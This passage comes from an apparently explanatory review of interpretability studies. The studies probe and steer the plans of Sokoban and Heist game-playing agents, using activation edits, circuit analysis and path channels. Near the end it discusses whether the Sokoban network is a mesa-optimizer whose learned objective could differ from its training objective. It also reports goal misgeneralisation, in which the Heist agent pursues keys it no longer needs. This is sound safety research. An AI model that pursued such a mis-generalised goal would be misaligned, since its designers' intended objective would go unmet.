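First, the next-target probe is much less accurate than the others. Its F1 score is 54.3%, so it may have captured only part of the information that the network uses, and an edit based on it would then change only that part. But differences in F1 score cannot explain the whole table. The next-box probe has a slightly higher F1 score than the agent-direction probe but a slightly smaller effect. The box-direction probe's F1 score is only 12 points higher than the next-box probe's, while its average effect is nine times as large. The probes could still differ more in how well they match what the network uses than their F1 scores suggest.

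Second, a change of target often does not require a different next move. If the player is six steps from a box, those six moves may be the same whichever target the box will go to, and the first pushes may be the same too. An edit could therefore succeed in changing the network's target for the box without changing the next move. The maze experiments had the same difficulty. A direction edit is easier to check because it specifies the move itself.

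Third, the next target is only one stage of the task. The overall goal is to get all four boxes onto targets, and none of the four probes reads it. The network may not need to store this goal separately, because it is the same in every level and training could have built it into the weights. Editing the next target would at most change the order in which the network fills the targets or which box goes where.

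### No direct contest between the representations

Taufeeque and colleagues steered with one probe at a time. A test of priority would require editing box directions to favour one route and agent directions to favour another, and they report no such trial. Agent-direction edits were also poorly suited to this test because they usually failed even without an opposing edit. They clearly worked only on the level with two equal routes, which would have been a good place to run the test.

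Arguably, every one of these edits created a conflict anyway, because changing the agent directions left the network's original box directions in place, and vice versa. Box-direction edits often prevailed in these conflicts, and agent-direction edits usually did not. This is evidence of an asymmetry, but the asymmetry has at least two explanations.

One explanation is that the later parts of the network give more weight to box directions, which would be priority in the sense used here. The other is that the network derives the player's route from the boxes' routes. Editing the box directions would then soon change the agent directions to match, whereas editing the agent directions would leave the box directions unchanged, and the network could use them to restore the player's original route at its next update. It has many opportunities to do this, with nine layer updates per move. Under this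 second explanation, the same results would appear even if the final choice of move depended entirely on agent directions.

In the second explanation, the order of computation produces the asymmetry, as in the example of the warehouse robot whose destination depended on its route. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by changing the box directions while holding the agent directions at their original values through all the updates. If the agent still followed the boxes' new route, box directions would have priority. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced how the network stores and extends its plans.

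The choice of measure also matters. The table's figures are for single time steps, and when Bush and colleagues steered whole routes in a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately, the success rates were in the opposite order. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than a general hierarchy, namely that in this network, editing box directions changes the next move much more reliably than editing any of the other three representations.

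### Where box-direction steering fails

Even box-direction edits failed about half the time on average, and in 17.5% of situations in the best case. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the network tends to avoid pushes that would make the level unsolvable. For instance, if an edit calls for pushing a box into a corner without a target, the agent may do something else. This probably explains part of the gap between the average and best-case effects, because the average covers many alternatives, including pushes of this kind.

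Box directions at the edited squares therefore do not fully determine the move. The network may have a separate representation of dangerous squares that counts against the edited direction, and this representation would then override the box plan. Alternatively, the process that builds box plans may remove a bad edited direction before it can affect the move, as it does with bad directions of its own. The box plan would then still determine the move, and the edit would have failed to change the plan for long enough.

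For someone who wants to control such a network, the two cases have much the same result. Steering works best when it pushes the network towards something it could reasonably have done anyway. The best-case figure of 82.5% mostly describes steering of this kind, so it would be a poor guide to how often an edit could force a harmful move or, in a network that had learned a bad habit, suppress a move that training had strongly favoured.

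The other limit is that the effect is brief. In the nearly empty level, the agent abandoned the prescribed route as soon as the edit stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the activations at squares off the prescribed route, which they did not edit and which still carry the network's earlier plan. Once the edit stops, the network can rebuild its plan from those activations.

This explanation fits the design of the DRC, in which each square's values depend on its neighbours and on memory from earlier steps. But the network would probably return to a good plan even if the edit had completely erased the old one, because its layers receive the picture of the board, with its walls, boxes and targets, at every update. The ResNet computes a long plan from the picture alone at every step. After four forced moves, the box and the player are also in new positions, so the best route from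 there may not have been part of the original plan.

An experimenter could test the two accounts by replacing the memory at every square with values from a run that followed the poor plan by itself. If the agent continued along the poor route, traces of the old plan left in memory would explain most of the recovery. If it still switched to the simpler route, the network would be recomputing that route from the board.

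Either way, the network can return to a better plan without a stored goal that overrides the edited plan. As in the maze agent, the network computes its plan again from the picture each time it runs. This counteracts the edit, which loses its effect when the experimenter stops reapplying it.

The DRC's own plans are not always good, so its recovery is not guaranteed. In one training level, without any steering, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, in which a planning program that works on one subgoal at a time undoes one while achieving the next. They found that such cases are rare.

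## Steering whole routes gives the opposite order, 2025

In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, box-direction edits changed the next move far more often than agent-direction edits (82.5% against 20.7% in the best case). When Bush and colleagues tried to steer their own DRC(3,3) along whole routes, agent-direction edits succeeded more often than box-direction edits.

### Entering a square and pushing a box off it

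Bush and colleagues trained probes for two facts about each square. The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the box push direction is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has one of four directions as its value, or "never" if the event will not happen in the rest of the level. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the team could label the squares only after the agent had finished a level.

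The probes predict how the player will enter a square and how a box will leave it, because the player pushes a box off a square by moving onto that square. Bush and colleagues also tested probes for the reverse, the direction in which the player will leave a square and the direction in which a box will arrive. These were moderately less accurate for the player and slightly less accurate for boxes.

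The main probes were more accurate for boxes than for the player. Averaged over the five values, the F1 scores in the network's three layers were 87%, 93% and 87% for boxes, compared with 80%, 86% and 85% for the player.

### One trial of each kind

In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, which the player can reach by a short path or a long one. Without any edit, the agent takes the short path. In one example, the team added the vector for "never" to squares along the short path and the vector for "down" to the first square of the long path. They repeated the "never" edits at every step but stopped the "down" edit once the player moved onto that square.

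After four steps, the probe showed a plan that followed the long path. The edits directly change the probe's output at the edited squares, but the team had edited only one square of the long path, so the network must have produced the rest of the new plan.

In a Box-Shortcut level, three boxes are next to targets, and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. The team added the box version of the "never" vector along the short route, and a direction vector, such as "right", to the square where the fourth box starts. They stopped adding the direction vector once the player had pushed the box off that square. They did not edit the agent-direction representation, so the network still had to find a path for the player to the correct side of the box.

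A trial of either kind succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route, so an agent that started along it and then turned back failed. The team designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. They ran every test with five separately trained probes and, for comparison, with five sets of random vectors of similar length.

### Success rates by layer

The team edited one layer at a time. The table gives the average success rates, with standard deviations across the five sets of vectors.

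| Layer | Agent steering | Random vectors, agent levels | Box steering | Random vectors, box levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

Agent steering was more successful than box steering in every layer, by 38 points in layer 1 and by about 18 in layers 2 and 3. Probe accuracy cannot explain this difference, because the box probes were more accurate. It also doesn't predict the best layer for box steering, which worked best in layer 3 even though the box probe was most accurate in layer 2.

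The random vectors were often surprisingly effective. In layer 3 of the agent levels, their five success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set of vectors sent the agent the long way in more than two-thirds of levels. This is probably because the random vectors still changed the activations on the short path. Almost any disturbance there could make the agent avoid that path, leaving only the long one.

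The baselines also make the size of the gap between agent and box steering uncertain. In layer 3, box steering beat random vectors by 76.5 points and agent steering beat them by 71, which reverses the order. This comparison is unfair to agent steering because its high baseline limited the possible gain to 72.2 points. In addition, the 200 levels of each type are versions of only 25 designs, and the standard deviations do not reflect how much results might vary with other designs.

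### Closing off the short path

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues varied the strength of the edits and edited between zero and three squares on the long route. As in other steering experiments, success fell when the vectors were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares increased success at low strengths and reduced it at high ones.

The team then dropped the "never" edits and used only direction vectors on the long route. Success fell for both kinds of steering, but much more for agent steering. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the player's path largely by avoiding certain squares, and relies less on avoidance when planning routes for boxes.

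Much of agent steering's success therefore came from closing off the short path. The 98.8% success rate shows that the agent-direction representation can control which path the player takes, but not that writing a direction into one square would usually be enough.

### Levels the agent cannot solve unaided

In the shortcut trials, the edits made the agent do worse. Bush and colleagues also built 200 "Cutoff" levels, in which the edits were meant to help. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target brings a quick reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable.

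The agent solved none of these levels by default, but it solved the vast majority when the team made it stand still for a few steps first. In a similar set of levels, the time it needed grew with the length of the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when the corridor was 14 squares long. During those steps, the probe showed the player's planned path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the player moved the first box out of the way.

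The team tried to produce the same change by editing one or two squares. The agent-only edit added a vector for the player stepping into the corridor to the target at its entrance. The box-only edit added a vector for pushing the first box out of the way to that box's square. A third edit combined both. The team applied the edits until the player moved the box, and counted a trial as a success if the agent solved the level.

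Which representation took priority depended on the layer. In layer 2, agent-only edits were highly successful, while box-only edits did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, box-only edits were much more successful than agent-only edits. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, so an agent-direction edit in layer 3 comes too late to trigger this check.

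These trials compare the two representations more fairly than the shortcut trials do, because both edits aim at the same outcome in the same levels and neither uses "never" vectors. They also show that the player's route can influence the boxes' routes, as well as the reverse. In layer 2, changing where the player would walk changed what the player did with a box. However, the network usually finds the solution that the edits steered it towards by itself when it has more time. The edits may therefore have succeeded by speeding up its planning, which is easier than overriding a finished plan.

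### The same tests on other networks

Bush and colleagues repeated the shortcut tests on three other networks, including a DRC with a single layer that runs nine times per move. Agent steering was again very successful, and box steering somewhat less so. Agent steering therefore works better than box steering in more than one trained network.

The other two networks had many layers, which makes it easier to see where each plan forms. In a ResNet with 24 blocks, the box probes became more accurate up to about layer 10 and the agent probes up to about layer 16. Both kinds of steering worked very well in the first layer, but agent steering remained more successful than box steering in later layers. The team attributes this to the network planning the boxes' routes before the player's. If so, an edit to the box routes in a late layer would come after the network had used them.

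The third network was a DRC with nine layers that each run once per move. Box steering worked much better in its sixth layer than in its eighth, although the probe was slightly more accurate in the eighth. Evidently, a probe can read a copy of the plan from a layer where changing that copy has little effect on behaviour.

Two observations of the main network also suggest that box plans come first. The probes showed fewer mistakes in its box plans than in its player plans, and the mistakes about the player were mostly in stretches between pushes. The network also formed routes from boxes to targets on boards with no player. Bush and colleagues conclude that it mainly plans for the boxes and adds the player's movements where needed. This is close to Taufeeque and colleagues' view that agent directions are secondary, even though the two teams got opposite steering results.

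### How the two designs differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect a success rate.

| | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 1,000 medium-difficulty benchmark levels | 200 of each type, from 25 handmade designs |
| Squares edited | One | Several on the short route and one on the long route |
| Duration | A single time step | Every step, or until the agent starts the long route |
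| Size of edit | Enough to bring the probe output to a set level | The same vector every time |
| Agent direction | How the player leaves a square | How the player enters a square |
| Success | The next move matches the edit | The agent solves the level by the long route |
| Input | A picture of a 10×10 board | Symbols for an 8×8 board |
| Training | 2 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| New ordinary levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

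Taufeeque and colleagues describe their test as the more rigorous one because it uses 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels and edits the activations more precisely. It therefore gives a better estimate of how often an edit changes a move in ordinary play, but it did not measure whether an edit can redirect a whole route.

The "never" edits are the most likely technical reason for the reversal. Bush and colleagues showed that agent steering depends on them more than box steering does, and Taufeeque and colleagues' single-square edits could not block a whole path. But without results from the same network under both designs, we can't tell whether removing these edits would be enough to restore the earlier order.

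Repeating an edit could matter too, because the DRC's memory carries over from step to step. If the memory kept half of an added vector until the next step, adding the vector at every step would build up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or nearly twice the original edit. Taufeeque and colleagues' method would not build up this way, because it adds only enough to reach a set value. Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their edits, but neither team reports comparing single and repeated edits on the same levels.

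Taufeeque and colleagues' agent edits may have been at a disadvantage because they defined agent direction by how the player leaves a square. In Bush and colleagues' network, probes for how the player enters a square were more accurate than probes for how the player leaves it. If the same is true of the network Taufeeque and colleagues steered, a vector for leaving would match the network's own representation less well and steer it less reliably. Bush and colleagues compared entering and leaving only by reading activations, not by steering.

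Differences in training are harder to assess. The longer-trained network's behavior may be harder to change. That network also lost 0.1 points per step in training, compared with 0.01 for the other, so its training penalized detours more. The larger penalty probably matters less than it seems, because both teams also discounted future rewards by 3% per step, which reduces a reward ten steps away by about a quarter. Neither team tested the other's network.

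### Why the rates do not show which representation has priority

In an Agent-Shortcut level, the player only has to walk a longer way across empty floor, while in a Box-Shortcut level it has to push a box along a longer route and may have to walk around the box at each turn. If a box route required six correct decisions and the agent made each one correctly 96.5% of the time, it would complete about 81% of the routes, close to the rate for layer 3. Steering could therefore have a strong influence on each push even if its success rate for the whole route is lower.

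The two kinds of level also differ in how much the edits conflict with the network's existing plan. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the player's two paths lead to the same boxes, so agent-direction edits have to overcome the network's tendency to take the short path but need not conflict with any box direction. In the benchmark levels, a different next move could easily disrupt a planned push. This may be why agent-direction edits did so well in one study and so badly in the other. It is also consistent with Taufeeque and colleagues' own result that agent-direction edits worked in a level with two equally good paths.

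For box steering to succeed in the shortcut levels, the player had to abandon the path the network had planned for the short way and push the box the long way, even though the team had not edited the agent directions. The high success rate in layer 3 shows that changing the box plan can also change the player's movements, but this could again reflect the order of computation rather than priority.

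Bush and colleagues did not test the two representations against each other either. When they edited both together in the Cutoff levels, both edits favoured the same solution. A direct test could use a level in which a box can be pushed left or right to equally distant targets. The experimenter would edit the box directions to favour pushing the box left, and the agent directions to lead the player to the box's left side, from which the player can only push it right.

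## How box plans turn into moves inside the Sokoban network, 2025 to 2026

Steering alone could not show whether box-direction edits change single moves more often because the network gives box directions more weight or because it derives the player's route from the boxes' routes. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer in the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how each activation depends on the others. They partly reverse-engineered the same DRC(3,3) they had earlier steered with probes. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

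### What the channels hold

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. The team inspected each channel, guessed what it encodes, and tested the guess. They found that 59 channels hold parts of the plan, and named these path channels. A strong value at one square of a path channel means a box or the player will later move in a certain direction from that square. Twenty path channels cover box movements, ten cover the player's movements, and 29 mix several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight encode the next move, eight mainly mark the targets, boxes or player, and 21 have no clear meaning.

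To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's values from the current board and the agent's later moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 66% for box channels, compared with 21% when the team used the board alone. For agent channels it was 51%, compared with 13%. For unlabelled channels it was 40%, compared with 16%, so some of them probably carry information about future moves too.

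Many channels are also shifted by a square or two relative to the board. A probe that reads and edits one square at a time would pick up a shifted channel's value for a neighbouring square. This may be partly why the probes steered the network less well than the channels did.

### From a box's path to a single move

A plan starts as short segments, which the network's convolutional kernels produce. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes each square's new value from the values around it. Some kernels activate squares ahead of a box, and others activate squares that lead to a target. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, activity begins to the right of a box and to the left of a target.

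Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen the segments one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A second kind adds turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only where it can't continue straight. Negative contributions at walls and targets stop the path from growing too far. These kernels explain how plans grow from both ends, which Bush and colleagues had observed with probes.

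The network then copies the boxes' paths into the agent channels. To push a box down, the player has to stand on the square above it, so one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find the player's path to the box. Together, the agent channels hold the player's full route, including both walks and pushes.

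The next stage extracts one move from this route. It has four "grid next action" channels, one for each direction, and the channel for the coming move activates at the player's square. Agent channels for the same direction raise its activation, while those for other directions lower it. Box channels also feed into this stage directly. Four "pooled next action" channels then spread the result over the whole board, and the last part of the network reads the move from them.

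After the move, kernels that detect the player and the boxes in their new positions add values of the opposite sign to the plan there, which deletes the step the agent has just taken.

### Steering each stage

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by editing each group of channels at 10,000 moments of play. They counted an edit as successful if it made the agent take any of the alternative moves they were aiming for. The best-case figures for the probes (82.5% for box directions and 20.7% for agent directions) are based on the same criterion.

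| Channels edited | Number of channels | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 4 | 99.7% (± 0.2) |
| Grid next action | 4 | 98.9% (± 0.4) |
| Box and agent movement together | 30 | 88.1% (± 1.9) |
| Box movement | 20 | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
| Agent movement | 10 | 53.2% (± 2.1) |

The scores for the next-action channels are nearly perfect because almost nothing after them could undo the edit. These scores confirm that the channels are the last stage of the decision. But the channels carry only the immediate move, so controlling them for one step does not control the plan.

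Editing both the box and agent channels scored only 1.8 points higher than editing the box channels alone, a difference within the margin of error. Editing the agent channels alone scored far lower. This seems odd at first, because the agent channels come between the box channels and the next-action channels, and an edit closer to the output should be harder to undo.

The team's explanation is that agent channels affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box, and that the team did not limit the test to such moments. This could account for the whole gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the tested moves were pushes and that agent edits never worked on those. The overall success rate of 53.2% would then mean that the edits worked on 89% (53.2/60) of the other moves, about the same as the score for box channels. The team does not report separate scores for pushes and walks.

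When the team edited channels instead of using a probe, the score for box steering rose by only four points, but the score for agent steering rose by more than 32. Much of the original gap between the two therefore came from a probe that captured the agent-direction representation badly, although it predicted the player's moves fairly well.

### What is left of the hierarchy

According to the probe study, the agent gives priority to box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. Any implications of the new results for that claim are inferred from the circuit and the scores, since the team did not test the two kinds of channel against each other.

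The network copies box paths into the agent channels and can use them to restore a player's route after an experimenter edits it. This circuit confirms that the order of computation explains at least part of the asymmetry.

However, some box channels also feed directly into the next-action channels, so box directions may have priority in the strict sense too during a push. Editing a box path while holding the agent channels fixed would test this. The channel labels make that test easier to design, but the team does not report running it.

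Box channels determine the pushes, agent channels determine how the player walks from one push to the next, and a later stage combines them, so "hierarchy" describes the circuit poorly. This division fits the shortcut trials, in which agent steering worked best on levels where the player only had to walk a different route. It also fits the level with two equally good paths to a box, where a single agent-direction edit determined the whole route.

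One result doesn't fit well with the circuit that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, in which information flows mainly from the boxes' plans to the player's plan. In Bush and colleagues' Cutoff levels, editing the player's path in layer 2 changed what the player did with a box, so information must be able to flow from the player's plan to the boxes' plans in their network. Either the two networks differ here, or the description of the circuit is missing a connection.

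### Choosing between two directions

The network also has to resolve conflicts that arise without an experimenter's intervention. At one square, its activations may support both pushing a box down and pushing it right. The channels for near-term moves inhibit one another, so a high value for one direction lowers the values for the others at that square. The team calls this winner-takes-all selection.

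In an example with invented numbers, a square starts with 0.55 for down and 0.45 for right. At each update, the network multiplies each value by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other value. The values become 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.9 and 0.1. The gap doubles each time. At the next update, the value for right falls below zero and that direction drops out.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared in the network's channels almost at once, with similar values at the box's square. By the end of the second step, the down-first path dominated because the down channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the right channels do. When the team set the connections between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active.

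This suggests that steering's effect depends on its timing. Before the network settles on a direction, a small push towards one could determine the outcome. Afterwards, the selected direction suppresses the others, so an edit has to overcome that suppression as well as the original difference. The team did not test edits before and after the selection, so the size of the timing effect is unknown.

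### Keeping later moves out of the contest

Selection would cause problems if it applied to the whole plan. One box may need to move right from a square now, and another may need to move down from the same square twenty moves later. These moves don't conflict, but if both were active in the near-term channels, one would suppress the other.

The network avoids this by storing the later move in separate long-term channels, which do not take part in the selection. Seven of the 20 box channels are long-term. The short-term channels predict moves well up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term channels predict them well from about ten to about 50 steps ahead.

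The team also traced how the network switches to the later move. Until the agent pushes the box right, the short-term channel for "right" prevents "down" from passing from the long-term channel to the short-term one. After the push, the network deletes that step from the plan and the blocking stops. "Down" then enters the short-term channel and can affect what the agent does.

Steering that edits the short-term channels may therefore leave a later plan intact elsewhere. That surviving plan could help the network return to its own plan after the edit stops, along with recomputing it from the picture. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

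### Backing out of a dead end

Extending a path one square at a time can lead into a dead end. To show how the network gets out, the team followed the path that grew backwards from the target on a 20×20 level, four times the area of the boards the network had trained on.

At the first junction, the path could continue up the board or turn left. It went up because the straight extension was stronger. The path was growing backwards, so this meant the box would later move down. The path then turned at a wall and continued until it reached a second wall.

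At the second wall, the channel became strongly negative. The extension kernels spread negative values as they do positive ones, so this value travelled back along the path and weakened it. At the junction, the activity for the first choice fell far enough for the alternative to replace it. The new path joined the one growing from the box, completing the plan.

When the team forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the network tried to run the path through the wall instead of backtracking.

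They then repeated this test on cases from 512 levels. In each case, the activity at a square of the plan had dropped by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases (± 5.0) in long-term channels and in 48.9% (± 3.3) in short-term channels.

The team expected the lower figure for short-term channels, where negative values also come from winner-takes-all selection and from rules that prevent unsolvable positions. The test measured activity in the plan, not the player's moves, so neither figure is a steering success rate like those in the table. The test also used only cases that already looked like backtracking, so the figures do not show how often the network abandons paths this way.

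Backtracking may explain some failures of box-direction steering. When an edit would send a box into a corner, negative values from the walls could spread to the edited square and cancel the edit before it affects the move.

### Why a 13-step path can beat a 7-step path

The strongest path wins, so the team compares a path's strength to a value function, the part of a planning program that estimates how good each option is. They wanted to know which kinds of path are strongest. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, so a good value function should score shorter paths higher.

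The team built a level with two paths from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both paths into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both, and the longer path won because it reached the target with higher activity. When the team left out three squares of the long path and two of the short one, the short path won.

The outcome depended on how much of the path remained to be completed, regardless of its total length. This hardly shows in normal play because paths grow at a limited speed, so a shorter path is usually complete first and then suppresses the others. The agent therefore takes short routes even though no part of the path channels measures length.

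This shortcut lowers the Sokoban score only slightly, since six extra pushes lose 0.6 points and finishing the level earns 10. The experiment covers only one level, and the team had to write an unusual starting state into the memory to separate the two explanations. Still, it shows that what looks like a preference for the shortest path in ordinary behaviour can be a preference for the first path that connects.

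### Plans and heuristics

The DRC might also play well because it has learned many rules of thumb, and the plan might matter less than the path channels suggest. To find which channels must carry information from step to step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored values in a group of channels with the values they would have had if the network had started with a blank memory one step earlier. The channels could still respond to the board, but they lost anything the network had built up over a longer time.

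When the team did this to the 59 path channels, the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To match the group sizes, the team also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The number of channels therefore explains only part of the difference.

This is good evidence that the network relies on a plan that it keeps and improves over several steps. It is weaker evidence about heuristics, because the test leaves intact any rule that the network can apply afresh to each picture, such as "don't push a box into a corner". The 10.5% measures how much the other channels depend on stored information, which may be much less than their total contribution.

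The team calls the channels it could not label "heuristics". The activity of these channels sometimes matters, and the network seems to use them more on difficult levels. According to the team, they raise or lower the activity of a path, so they influence which plan wins and do not compete with the plan for control of the next move. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether plans or heuristics have priority.

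The team is confident that the unlabelled channels affect the move only through the short-term path channels, because several path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. This doesn't prove the claim, since the unlabelled channels could also affect the move by another route. A better test would be to change the unlabelled channels while holding the path channels fixed and see whether the move changes.

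Several kinds of behaviour remain unexplained:

- The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, switches to another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The account does not cover how or when it switches.
- Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every possible direction, but only when the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart.
- Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan, even when the change has no bearing on which plan is best.

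The last of these matters most for steering. If small, irrelevant changes can switch the plan, an edit may work in one position and fail in a nearly identical one. Even an experimenter who knew all the path channels could not then predict where the edit would work.

### Fixing a failure on larger boards

An explanation of this kind should also help repair the network when it fails. The DRC can work on boards larger than 10×10 if a simpler readout replaces its last part, but it fails on some large levels that look easy. For example, it solves a zigzag corridor only up to a size of 15×15.

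The network failed on a 40×40 board because the activity of a path in its path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends never met. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level at 40×40. It had previously failed the dead-end level at 30×30.

As with steering, larger weight multipliers did not always work better. At a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere became chaotic. Multiplying all the weights, or only those of the path channels, worked less well than the targeted change.

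### Evidence from other networks

*Interpreting learned search* covers a single trained network. The researchers could not prove that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban work the same way, but they were fairly confident of it because several teams had trained such networks and found similar abilities.

Work on other designs supports the more general finding that such networks hold readable plans. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the player's moves to recurrent Sokoban networks of different depths. The shallower network's plan was less complete at first but caught up within the first few steps, and the network solved nearly as many levels. The experiment did not test steering, so it does not show whether the plans respond to steering in the same order.

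In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld Bush and colleagues' results. The agents recovered 75.8% of 11 findings on average. They did best at finding representations of future moves and worse at interventions, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. Du and Chung were measuring the agents' research ability, so the study provides little evidence about the network itself. It does suggest that the plan is much easier to find than the mechanism behind it.

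### Does the network have a goal of its own?

The boldest claim in *Interpreting learned search* is that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The idea matters for safety because that objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

Taufeeque and colleagues have changed their position over time. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, they called the network a mesa-optimizer because it plays better with extra time. In the probe study, they concluded with low confidence that it does not search, in the sense of producing several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once or had any way to compare them.

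The network represents several competing paths at once. Through backtracking and winner-takes-all selection, it weakens a path when there is evidence against it and selects the strongest. On this basis, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues now call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They describe its scoring mechanism more cautiously, as "sort of a value function".

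The caution seems right, because the strength of a path reflects how soon it connected, which walls it ran into and small differences between the weights for each direction, not expected reward. A separate output, needed for training, estimates reward, and the earlier probes could read this estimate from the whole board almost perfectly. The team thinks the network computes it by counting the squares on the planned path. So the network seems to use path length to estimate reward but not to choose the plan.

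The path channels serve roughly the objective "connect each box to a target by a path that works". The team points out that this differs harmlessly from the training reward. The network can pursue this objective for any arrangement of boxes and targets, but it can't switch to a different kind of objective, such as keeping boxes off the targets. An earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, found the same limit. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small maze network that also spreads negative values back from dead ends. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but says its range of goals is too limited for it to be useful in studying more capable ones.

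The DRC also lacks a clear goal representation, meaning activations that an experimenter could edit to send it somewhere else. The best candidates are the channels that mark targets. Removing the activity of one of them, which combines targets with boxes and the player's future positions, changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. But the steering scores do not include these channels. An experiment could move a target in these channels without changing the input image, then check whether the network plans a path to the new location and pushes a box there.

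Even if that worked, it would change only where the boxes go. The tendency to connect boxes to targets at all lies in the kernels, which are weights, so changing the activations doesn't alter it. Steering can therefore redirect this objective or interrupt it temporarily, but the network will start building paths to the targets again at its next update.

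## An agent trained to collect goals in a fixed order, 2026

Sokoban has only one kind of goal, and *Searching for Goals*, a study of an agent in a different game, describes switching a Sokoban agent to another goal as infeasible. Heist, a game from the same Procgen collection as the cheese maze, has four kinds of goal. The agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. Each key opens a matching lock, and the level ends when the agent reaches a gem.

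A master's student at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, trained a network on Heist and examined how it chooses its next target. The network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese agent. It trained for about 800 million steps on unlimited generated levels, because a network this small did not learn to play well from a fixed set of a few hundred. It then earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

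### Blue first, even without locks

For the main tests, the student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put one key or the gem in each of its four arms, varying the positions between trials. The agent went for the blue key first in about 93% of trials, although it could have gone straight to the gem.

In ordinary levels with all three keys, the locks force this order on the agent. Training therefore gave it no reason to distinguish "collect the blue key because it opens the way" from "collect the blue key whenever there is one". Without the locks, the agent still navigates well but pursues keys it no longer needs, which is a mild case of goal misgeneralisation. Di Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can reduce the problem, so adding levels with keys but no locks might help here.

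The agent roughly follows a simple rule: it heads for the first item still in the maze, in the order blue key, green key, red key, gem. Some training levels contain only the gem, and in those it goes directly to the gem rather than looking for a blue key.

### The same channels for every target

The student recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze to see how the network distinguishes the four targets. At each step, the network also processed three altered copies of the picture, which differed only in the object at the end of the arm. The student then averaged each channel's activations over the grid.

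The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. As the agent walked, a channel's average activation rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object, but the curve for one object lay above the curve for another. The correlation between the curves averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a, which is the last convolutional layer. Some of this similarity is expected because the walls and the agent's movements were identical in the four versions. The steady gap between the curves is better evidence that a channel's level carries information about the object.

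The student also considered whether each channel might mix separate signals, one for each object. A sparse autoencoder can often separate such mixtures. It is a second network that rewrites the activations using a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. The student trained five for each of the two layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. Replacing the original activations with their output left the agent's performance almost unchanged, but a single feature, like a single channel, still responded to several objects at different levels.

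Mini and colleagues, by contrast, found channels dedicated to the cheese. The student suggests that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one. Network size could also explain the difference. The cheese agent had 128 channels at the point where Mini and colleagues looked, while the Heist agent has 32 in the layer the student studied most, so it has less room to give each target its own channels.

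### Shifting a whole layer

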